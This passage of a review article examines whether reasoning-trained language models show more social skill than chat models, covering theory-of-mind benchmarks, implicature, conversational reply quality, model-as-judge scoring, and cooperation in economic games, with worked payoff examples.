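# Reasoning ability and social skill in AI models: the evidence from tests of cooperation, trust and teamwork

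## Reasoning models, general capability and social skill

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, whereas an ordinary chat model answers directly. Reasoning models are much better than chat models at mathematics and code, and researchers have asked whether they also have more social skill, meaning the ability to understand other people, respond well to them, cooperate and work in a team. The question has some practical importance because language models now act in commerce, trading and other settings where the parties' interests only partly match. Published studies support opposite answers.

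In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado argued that reasoning makes models more selfish. They had models from four developers play games in which helping others means giving something up. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed to a common fund in 20 of 100 trials, compared with 96 for the company's chat model GPT-4o. The title comes from research on humans by the psychologist David Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided quickly cooperated more than people who took their time. Researchers still dispute how to interpret that result.

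Evidence that smarter models have better social skills concerns other kinds of behaviour. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that reasoning models coped better with changes to the wording and story of psychological tests about what other people believe. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied large groups of AI agents that recommended songs one after another while seeing how many recommendations each song already had. Chat models drifted two to three times as far from their independent judgement as reasoning models did.

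A model could easily resist group pressure and also keep its money for itself. Whether a model looks selfish also depends on the game. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is also the best choice for the player. The chat models did not always cooperate. This result fits the incentive-following hypothesis that better reasoning moves behaviour towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, whether or not that is cooperation.

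### How a reasoning model differs from a chat model

For both kinds of model, a developer first trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a chat model, the developer then trains the network on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers.

A reasoning model goes through an additional training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the outputs that earned a reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that for DeepSeek-R1, an openly documented reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the model's code, and gives a further reward for setting the reasoning apart in the right format.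 No human has to write out the reasoning steps. None of these rewards concerns other people, so any effect of this stage on social behaviour is a by-product.

Chain-of-thought reasoning is older than reasoning models. Users of earlier chat models had found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved answers to mathematical and logical problems. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason this way without being told to. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking on each problem. On that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%.

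Researchers disagree about how much new ability this training creates. De Haan and colleagues cite work suggesting that reasoning models are mostly more reliable at finding answers the underlying model could already reach. They interpret their own results the same way, as evidence that the models reach the right answer more robustly, not that they reason about minds in a new way.

The first reasoning models were separate products. Developers later built single models with a thinking mode that users could switch on or off, such as "extended thinking" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many models now have a graded setting called reasoning effort. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, each effort level in Claude models sets a default for how often and how deeply the model thinks.

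As of late 2026, nearly all leading models reason, and the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is blurring. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists thinking as always on for both models, and a request that tries to disable it returns an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives a similar rule for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, while GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still accept an effort level of "none". Google's *Gemini thinking* says that users cannot turn thinking off in Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and that the "minimal" level on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash makes thinking unlikely but still possible.

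Chat models may also be becoming more like reasoning models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models withheld cooperation in one-off games whether or not they reasoned first. They speculate that developers now train all their models, including chat models, on text generated by reasoning models. If so, a 2026 chat model is a poor stand-in for a model unaffected by reasoning training.

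### General capability and its proxies

General capability is what scores on many benchmarks have in common. A model that does well on one hard test tends to do well on others. Researchers can't observe general capability directly, so they use a proxy.

One proxy is a public preference ranking. A website shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better, and a formula like the one behind chess ratings turns the votes into an order of models. Its weakness is that the order depends on what visitors ask. In a small vote of this kind that OpenAI ran in 2024, its own human trainers preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some natural-language tasks. The order of these two models on a public site could therefore depend on whether its visitors mostly wanted help with code or with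 letters.

The other common proxy is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The tests include business projects with thousands of source files, changes to open-source software and a set of 1,000 difficult questions. No category covers social skill. This is an advantage for research on how the index relates to social skill, because a correlation between the index and a social test does not arise simply from shared items.

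A different weakness of the index is that its contents keep changing. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor, although no model had become worse. A score therefore means little without its version number. Raschka's (2026) public gallery of model designs stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields for this reason.

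Popular leaderboards include almost no tests of how models deal with others. Tewolde and colleagues reviewed the hundreds of benchmarks that three leaderboards tracked in April 2026 and found only two entries on systems with several agents: Vending-Bench and a group of financial knowledge tests.

### Four parts of social skill

Li and Shirado define social intelligence as the ability to make decisions that optimise outcomes through exchange and interaction with others. The definition suits economic games, but it combines several things that researchers test separately, four of which are useful to distinguish.

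Understanding others is largely what psychologists call theory of mind, which means working out what another person believes, wants, intends or feels. The classic test is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there.

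Responding to others is how a model uses that understanding in conversation, for instance whether it comforts someone in distress or tells a user something unwelcome in a way they can take in. Willingness to cooperate, or cooperative disposition, is how readily a model chooses to help or contribute, rather than its ability to do so. Competence in a team covers the skills needed for joint work, such as sharing information, dividing tasks, coordinating, and using a colleague's judgement without simply copying it.

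A model can be willing to help others without being good at using arrangements that reward helping, and the reverse is also possible, as *CoopEval* shows. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play one-off games in which each player earns most by not helping. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, still helped about half the time in most of the games, while Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on almost never did. The researchers then let players hand their decision to a mediator, a neutral program with a published plan that could help those who had also handed over their decision and protect them from those who had not. With the mediator available, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.87 and GPT-4o 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when nobody helps and 1 the payoff when everybody does. Some of GPT-4o's generosity in the original games may have been noise, since in some transcripts it identified the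 most profitable action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

### The games

Most experiments on cooperation use a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not contributing but all are better off if everyone contributes. Cooperating means choosing the action that helps the group over the one that is best for oneself, and defecting means doing the opposite.

The simplest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Tewolde and colleagues used, both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Cooperating thus lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

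If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, an action that earns its player more than any alternative, whatever the others do. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, but each could then gain by defecting.

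The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In a simple version, four players hold 100 points each, and each either puts all 100 into a common fund or keeps them. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among all four, including those who put nothing in. If everyone contributes, the fund of 400 becomes 800 and each player ends with 200. If nobody does, each ends with 100. If only three contribute, the fund of 300 becomes 600 and each player receives 150. The three contributors end with 150, while the free-rider, who kept the original 100, ends with 250.

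The table gives one player's final points for every number of contributors among the other three.

| Other players who contribute | If this player contributes | If this player keeps the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points leaves a player 50 points better off in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. The fund doubles each point and splits it equally among the four players, so the contributor gets back only half a point. If player *i* contributes *c<sub>i</sub>* and all contributions add up to *C*, the player ends with 100 − *c<sub>i</sub>* + *C*/2. Each point contributed raises the group's total by one point and lowers the contributor's own total by half a point.

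A low contribution rate is good evidence of a model's disposition only if the prompt leaves the goal open. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was following instructions.

The trust game also involves prediction. One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns. In many experiments the investor moves first, but *CoopEval* has both choose at once. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10 points. If the investor invests and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If the investor doesn't invest and the partner chose to share, the investor gets 6 and the partner gets 2. If the investor doesn't invest and the partner chose to keep, each gets 4.

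Keeping is the partner's dominant strategy. The investor has none, because investing earns 10 points instead of 6 if the partner shares, but 0 instead of 4 if the partner keeps. The investor therefore has to predict what the partner will do, which takes an understanding of others as well as a willingness to cooperate. An investor who expects the partner to be self-interested will hold back, and both will end up with 4 points instead of 10.

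All of this describes one-shot play, in which the players meet only once. In repeated play, the same players meet again and remember what happened, so they can reward cooperation and punish defection. A player using tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

Whether cooperation is then worthwhile depends on δ, the probability of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a partner might cooperate until the first defection and defect in every round after that. Against this partner, a player who always cooperates can expect a total of 2/(1 − δ) points. A player who always defects gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is ½ or more. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which gives an expected 10 points for cooperating and 7 for defecting.

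Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because permanent defection by everyone is still an equilibrium of the repeated game. Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. In a known final round, defection is dominant again because no rounds follow. The players then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Li and Shirado avoided this problem in their ten-round games by telling the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

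### Three kinds of comparison

If a reasoning model behaves differently from a chat model in one of these games, whether reasoning caused the difference depends on which models the researchers compared.

A cross-model correlation relates general capability scores to social scores across many models. Hashemi and colleagues plotted their 13 models against version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and found that models with higher scores followed the crowd less. This design can cover many developers and model sizes, and it shows whether capability helps predict social behaviour, but it is weak evidence about cause. The study's five reasoning models formed a separate cluster from its eight chat models on the index, so the data cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other things that make a model capable. Raschka similarly notes that training data, later training, tools,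 reasoning settings and computing time can all contribute to a gap between two scores on the index.

A sibling comparison sets a developer's reasoning model against the same developer's chat model, for example o1 against GPT-4o, or DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. This removes some of the differences between companies, but it measures the effects of reasoning training together with those of every other change the developer made. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several such changes. DeepSeek started from the base model of V3 and trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before the main reinforcement learning. It then did another round of training on reasoning and other material, including writing, and a second stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. If R1 shares money more or less readily than V3, any of these steps could be the cause. Outsiders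 have no comparable account of how o1 and GPT-4o were trained.

In a same-weights comparison, researchers test one model with thinking on and off, or with different amounts of thinking. The weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training, are identical in both conditions, so a difference in behaviour must come from the thinking or from whatever else the setting changes. This is the best of the three designs for showing how deliberation affects a choice as the model makes it. It cannot show the effects of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both conditions. For example, reasoning training could have made a model less generous even with thinking off, and this comparison would not detect that change.

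Researchers can avoid part of this problem by prompting a chat model to work in steps, as Li and Shirado did with GPT-4o, but then the content of the steps matters as well as their number. In one of their trials, the model's own list of steps ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest".

It is also becoming harder to compare the same model with thinking on and off. De Haan and colleagues could turn thinking off entirely in only one of the models they tested, Claude. With Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, researchers can only compare less thinking with more. Asking for a quick answer in the prompt is no substitute, because Anthropic found that this did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

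## Understanding other people and replying to them

Studies of models from 2024 to 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning helps models understand others. Of the four parts of social skill, this one seems the most likely to benefit from a long chain of thought, because a reader can work out step by step what a character in a story knows, much as in a logic puzzle. Replying well is a separate task, and a model that analyses a conversation accurately can still write a poor reply.

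### Beliefs about beliefs

False-belief tasks harder than the Sally and Anne story concern what one character believes about another's beliefs. A question's order is the number of nested mental states in it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are in a kitchen with a pepper in a basket. Ana leaves. Ben moves the pepper to a drawer and leaves too, and then Cleo moves it to a jar.

| Order | Question | Answer |
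|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the pepper? | Jar |
| 1 | Where does Ben think the pepper is? | Drawer |
| 2 | Where does Ana think Ben thinks the pepper is? | Basket |
| 3 | Where does Cleo think Ana thinks Ben thinks the pepper is? | Basket |

Ben last saw the pepper in the drawer, so he thinks it is still there. Ana left while the pepper was in the basket and Ben was in the room, so she assumes that Ben still thinks it is in the basket. Cleo saw Ana leave before Ben moved anything, so Cleo knows Ana assumes this. Each extra order requires tracking one more person's view of what the others saw.

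### Reasoning and chat models on three benchmarks

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with chat models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. HiToM uses stories like the one about the pepper, but with more characters, some deception and questions up to the fourth order. ToMATO uses conversations between language models playing roles, with questions up to the second order about what the characters believe, want, feel, intend and know. ToMBench covers a similar range of mental states in short everyday stories, but only at the first order.

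The table shows the proportion of correct answers for each pair, with the chat model's score first. The Qwen3 rows are same-weights comparisons, and the others are sibling comparisons.

| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 0.607 → 0.547 | 0.822 → 0.792 | 0.797 → 0.803 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 0.607 → 0.747 | 0.822 → 0.817 | 0.797 → 0.818 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.694 → 0.549 | 0.782 → 0.749 | 0.763 → 0.801 |
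| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 0.558 → 0.481 | 0.705 → 0.648 | 0.674 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 0.586 → 0.680 | 0.732 → 0.714 | 0.754 → 0.775 |

The reasoning model in each of the five pairs scored higher than its counterpart on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO, while on HiToM it scored higher in two pairs and lower in three. The differences on ToMBench and ToMATO are mostly small, between 0.005 and 0.057, but those on HiToM are as large as 0.145. The two Qwen3 models follow the same pattern on ToMBench and ToMATO as the other pairs, so differences in how developers trained their models cannot fully explain the results.

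On ToMBench, reasoning improved the answers to questions about beliefs and emotions in all five pairings. The largest gain was for Qwen3-8B on beliefs, from 0.656 to 0.833. On questions about desires, three pairings improved and two got worse.

Some of these questions have debatable answers. In one ToMBench story, a manager who supports an employee looks through the employee's review form and then nods as he walks past. According to the answer key, the manager wants to tell the employee that he will get a high evaluation. Another answer choice is that the manager is greeting him, which many readers might find just as plausible. A wrong answer to such a question can mean that a model disagreed with the people who wrote the test.

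### Whether long thinking causes the errors

Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation itself damages theory of mind. On HiToM, most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were in very long responses, with a peak at about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When the researchers raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest, its HiToM score fell from 0.838 to 0.693. Effort made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks.

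A limit on output length could produce much of this pattern. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed the setting. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the cap corresponds to about 8,200 characters, close to where R1's errors peak. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning gives no answer, which a grader would presumably mark wrong. Gong and colleagues don't report how many answers were unfinished, even in their appendices.

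Several of their other results would also be expected if the cap cut off many answers. R1 scored 0.988 on zeroth-order questions but only 0.196 on fourth-order ones, where its responses were longest, while DeepSeek-V3 still scored 0.608 on fourth-order questions. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 0.481 to 0.706. They attribute the gain to less thinking, but forcing the model to answer also ensured that it gave an answer before reaching the cap. Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens, which hardly shortens its thinking because the cap was already 2,048.

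The same problem affects a method called Slow-to-Fast, which ends the thinking when the model is about to write "wait" for the third time. It raised the HiToM score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs from 0.571 to 0.701, again by making the model commit to an answer. The low score of o3 at high effort could have the same cause if the cap applied to it and included its hidden reasoning. The paper doesn't specify which models had an adjustable limit.

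Gong and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models search the answer options for a match instead of working through the story. Without the options, R1's HiToM score rose from 0.549 to 0.691. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.481 to 0.629 with thinking on but fell slightly with thinking off. This is better evidence of a bad reasoning habit, although a HiToM question can have fifteen options, and a model that no longer considers each of them may also finish sooner.

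Unfinished answers are less likely to explain the losses on ToMATO, where long responses were less closely linked to errors. Stopping the thinking early raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.648 to 0.700 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.714 to 0.728, both still just below their scores with thinking off. The researchers also read incorrect chains of thought and found real mistakes, such as assuming that a character knew about a move that happened after he had left the room. They don't report how common each mistake was.

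The results therefore support the claim that reasoning gives no dependable advantage on these tests, but they don't establish that long thinking is harmful. Some reasoning clearly helped on HiToM. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step, its score rose from 0.665 to 0.723, and Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off improved from 0.525 to 0.647. (The starting scores in this experiment are lower than the same models' scores in the table, for reasons the paper leaves open.)

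Thinking also changed which questions a model could answer. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B solved 58 in both modes, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with thinking off. Choosing the better mode for each question would have raised its score to 61%, compared with 45% with thinking always on and 40% with it always off. Nobody has a rule for choosing this well, and some of the difference between the modes is probably luck, so 61% is an upper limit.

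### Rewording the tests

De Haan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with different tests. They gave standard psychological tests to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5, Grok 3 mini, and a Claude model with thinking on and off. The models were close to perfect on most of them, including Claude with thinking off, so these tests could not reveal much about reasoning. Claude's largest difference was on a test about long stories with many characters, where it answered 100% of the questions correctly with thinking on and 92% with thinking off.

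The more informative test used altered versions of simple false-belief stories. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman showed that small alterations made GPT-3 fail such tasks. Newer models might have seen Ullman's examples in training, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. He then reads the label, and the model must complete a sentence about what he believes is in the box.

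With thinking off, Claude replied that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, saying that Jake had just put the toys there. The researchers gave half credit for answers like this. Over the 14 questions, Claude scored 10 points with thinking on and 7 with thinking off. With thinking off, it still earned at least half credit on all ten questions it solved with thinking on.

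This is partly why de Haan and colleagues describe the benefit as robustness. The wording misled the model more easily when it answered without thinking. They also point to FANToM, a benchmark of conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say. A model gets credit for a set of questions only if it answers all of them correctly, so even occasional mistakes can lower its score a lot. They cite a 2025 study by Kim, Sclar and others, in which GPT-4o passed the strictest FANToM measure 11% of the time and o1-preview passed it 44% of the time.

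A stronger test would compare the reasoning model with its base model, the network before any conversational or reasoning training. Researchers would sample many answers to each question from both models and measure how often each model gets at least one right. If the base model did as well as the reasoning model after enough attempts, training would have made success more reliable without adding a new ability. De Haan and colleagues recommend this test but did not run it. Claude with thinking off is not a base model, and 14 questions put to one model are weak evidence for a general effect.

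Thinking did not help with every alteration. In four of the questions, the object was in plain view. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest instead of inside it, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes back. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. No model fully solved any of the four questions, and only GPT-5 got partial credit.

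De Haan and colleagues suspect that these stories require a mental picture of the scene. The models may instead have matched the story to a famous test and given its usual answer. The researchers doubt that such matching explains the models' success in general, because it would not account for improvements on other kinds of test, but it could still explain these failures.

The 2025 results also conflict with the idea that more thinking is always worse. As o1's effort rose from low to high, its average on a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories rose from 67.8% to 73.0%, and its strictest FANToM score rose from 28.3% to 37.9%. The smaller o3-mini averaged about 64% on the reworded stories at every effort level, but its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on questions about false beliefs and fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on questions about true beliefs.

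With more thinking, o3-mini more often answered as if characters were mistaken, even when they had seen everything. On a benchmark with only false-belief questions, this would have looked like a large improvement in theory of mind.

### Theory of mind during a game

All these tests use fixed texts, whereas we normally come to understand people while interacting with them. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests models in a word game for three players. Alice and Bob are teammates who know four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice draws a code of three digits and gives a public hint for each digit. If the code is 2-3-4, she could use the hints "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff" to lead Bob to "jazz", "thunder" and "plane".

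Eve, the opponent, sees the hints but not the keywords, and also tries to guess the code. All players learn the right code at the end of each turn, so Eve gradually learns which kinds of hint belong to which digit. Alice has to give hints that are clear to Bob but obscure to Eve, so she must consider what each of them knows.

Two more tasks measure theory of mind directly. In one, a model playing Eve guesses the keywords. In separate prompts, the researchers then reveal the real keywords and ask what Eve believed before, or what another interceptor who hadn't seen them would believe. In the other task, a model playing Alice predicts Eve's guess. If Alice expects Eve to get the code right almost every time, she fails to account for the fact that Eve doesn't know the keywords, and she also had good reason to choose different hints.

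The leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse on these tasks than older models. Language models in general also played the game worse than humans and simple programs that choose hints by word similarity. The game doesn't involve mathematics, long documents or tracking objects, so weaknesses in those areas can't explain the result.

Randomness might explain some of it. In the strict version of the keyword task, a model passes only if the belief it reports matches its guess in the separate prompt. Lupu and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but many reasoning models don't offer this setting. Such a model might report a sensible earlier belief and still fail because its guesses vary between runs. The lenient version avoids this problem by accepting any answer other than the real keywords.

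### Taking people literally

Understanding people also means understanding what they leave unsaid. Someone who says "some students passed" usually implies that not all of them did, although the sentence would also be true if they all had. Linguists call this an implicature. Similarly, "or" often implies "not both".

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how thinking affects these inferences in 40 open and seven closed reasoning models. A typical question gave the sentence "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. The researchers compared most models' answers with and without thinking, and GPT-5's answers at high and minimal effort.

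Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. In Qwen3-32B, the proportion of answers that included the implicature fell by 51 percentage points for "some" and 47 for "or". In GPT-5, it fell by 21 and 19 points. Four open models became less literal, five showed no significant change, and one shifted only when the answers were "yes" and "no".

The effect does not hold for all recent models. Thinking made DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 9 points more likely to read "some" as "not all", and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 17 points more likely. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the direction of the shift depended on the form of the question. It moved 21 points in the same direction as the DeepSeek models on yes-or-no questions, but 5 points towards the literal reading when it had three options.

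Unfinished answers are less of a concern here than in the study by Gong and colleagues, because Kou and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens of thinking and calculated their percentages only from answers that chose one of the readings. They also cut a model's chain of thought at different points and made it answer, to see how its answer develops. With no thinking text, Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" reading 36% of the time. This rose to 52% after 128 tokens and fell to 1% by the end. In two thirds of the chains, an early forced answer was "not all" and the final answer was literal.

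Gong and colleagues speculated that long deliberation can overwrite a correct first intuition. Kou and colleagues show something similar for a narrow class of words. The literal reading is not an error, since a speaker who says "some" has not ruled out "all", but it risks a misunderstanding. If a user reports that "some of the tests failed", an assistant with thinking on is more likely to allow for the possibility that they all did.

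Thinking made Qwen3-8B worse at one kind of everyday inference, but it helped the model understand meanings that depend on context. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves", the listener has to infer that the answer is no. Thinking raised the model's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers like this and by 10.7 points on figurative language.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics does not by itself explain the habit of reading literally. In OLMo 3, an openly documented model family, the rate of the "not all" reading fell from 76% to 40% after training on written chains of thought. It was 78% after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, starting from the same base model.

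### Analysing a conversation and replying to it

A person can understand why a friend is upset and still say the wrong thing. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) measured understanding and replying separately, using real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Each conversation ended with a message that was hard to answer, such as a sarcastic remark, a rejection or a test of the other person's commitment.

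Eight models and one human expert, a graduate student with a background in psychology, responded to 312 of these conversations. They first analysed the other person's motive, its cause and the emotion behind the message, then chose an aim and a strategy, and wrote a reply. They also wrote a direct reply without the analysis. Three annotators scored everything from 0 to 10. In the table, the analysis score is the average over the five steps. The last column shows how often annotators preferred the reply that followed an analysis to the direct one.

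| | Analysis | Direct reply | Reply after analysis | Reply after analysis preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 6.57 | 6.40 | 6.13 | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.06 | 5.94 | 5.73 | 37.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.78 | 5.37 | 5.07 | 31.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 7.68 | 5.28 | 5.32 | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.93 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6.62 | 4.54 | 5.07 | 48.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6.51 | 4.47 | 4.85 | 39.0% |
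| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 6.42 | 5.47 | 5.06 | 32.9% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 4.53 | 5.00 | 4.63 | 33.1% |

Five models scored higher than the expert on analysis, but none matched the expert's replies. Doubao 1.5 Pro Character scored by far the lowest on analysis but wrote better direct replies than GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the eight models, the correlation between analysis and direct replies is only about 0.44, and it is uncertain because there are so few models.

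The models' advantage in analysis may partly come from thoroughness. They wrote longer and more varied analyses than the expert, who tended to record a first impression, and the scoring gave full marks for depth. The models did best when the other person's challenge was explicit, such as a demand to prove one's worth. Their analysis scores were lowest for euphemism, ambiguity, irony and vagueness, where the meaning is mostly implied.

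For all eight models, annotators more often preferred replies written directly, without chain-of-thought reasoning, and Huang and colleagues conclude that such reasoning consistently makes replies worse. But Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 Max received higher average scores when they analysed the situation first. Preferences and scores can differ because annotators had to pick a winner even when both replies had the same score. Analysing the situation first could have prevented some very bad replies while making many adequate ones slightly less natural.

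One of the researchers' examples shows how an analysis can mislead a model. The model decided that the best strategy was to shift the topic, then changed the subject abruptly. Annotators much preferred the reply it wrote without analysing the conversation first, which moved from an argument about a phone call to light companionship.

The content of the analysis also affects reply scores. In a follow-up with 100 conversations, Doubao 1.5 Pro's replies scored an average of 4.32 with the full analysis, 5.91 without the question about the other person's motive, and 3.41 without the model's own communication strategy.

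The experiment doesn't directly compare reasoning models with chat models. For chain of thought, models filled in a fixed form with five headings, and models that reason by default may also have reasoned before their "direct" replies. The human expert also did worse after filling in the form, which suggests the form itself was partly responsible for the worse results.

To get full marks, a reply had to take the initiative and convey "social value and personal charisma", a standard that suits flirtation better than comforting someone. Only one person wrote the human replies, so other experts might have done better or worse.

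A second benchmark, AttuneBench, used different conversations and also showed a gap between analysing and replying. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 real conversations between people and language models, and had the participants annotate each turn themselves. The company Pareto, whose researchers helped create the benchmark, explains in *Introducing AttuneBench* that only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what kind of response they wanted. According to the AttuneBench website, a Qwen model was the strongest at judging conversations as a whole, but its own replies scored lowest, 9 points below those of the next-lowest model.

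### Scoring replies with another model

Human annotation is expensive, so benchmark developers often use a language model as the judge. A well-known example is EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence that has changed a great deal since Paech (2023) introduced it. The original version had 60 questions and needed no judge. Models read a dialogue and predicted how intensely the characters felt various emotions.

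Scores on that version closely followed general capability, with a correlation of 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Paech suggested that the two tests might capture similar aspects of broad intelligence. However, the result applies only to recognising emotions in a text, and SI-Bench and AttuneBench both show that a model can do this kind of task well and still reply badly.

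Version 3 of EQ-Bench tests replies. Models take part in difficult role-plays, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares their responses two at a time. It rates them on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity and how well the message suits its audience. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the comparisons into Elo scores like those in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that model *A* beats model *B* is

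1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>B</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*)/400</sup>),

where *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>* are their scores. A lead of 100 points thus corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Because the task and the scoring are both new, the 0.97 correlation from 2023 is no evidence that the order in version 3 follows general capability.

An Elo score of this kind measures what the judge prefers, which may differ from what people prefer. On AttuneBench, a Mistral model's ratings of conversation quality agreed with the participants' ratings no better than chance. Models can be unreliable even at simpler judgements. Kou and colleagues tried using language models to classify free-form answers as literal or not, but the best model's agreement with human labels was only 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used multiple-choice answers for their main results instead.

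A judge may also favour writing that resembles its own, which would benefit other Claude models on EQ-Bench 3. The leaderboard shows a 95% confidence interval for each score, but a bias in all of the judge's ratings would not widen these intervals. Repeating the comparisons with a judge from another developer would reveal some of this bias. Ratings from the people the replies were meant for would be a better check, since two judges can share a mistaken idea of what is comforting.

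## Cooperating when self-interest says not to

A model can work out exactly what its partner believes and still keep all its points. The claim that reasoning makes models selfish comes mainly from two studies, Li and Shirado's and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Both tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, none of which is still a leading model.

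### Six games with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado tested models from four developers in their preprint and added Qwen3-30B, from a fifth developer, Alibaba, in the published version. Every model played each of six games 100 times. The prompts gave the rules but no goal, and described everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain.

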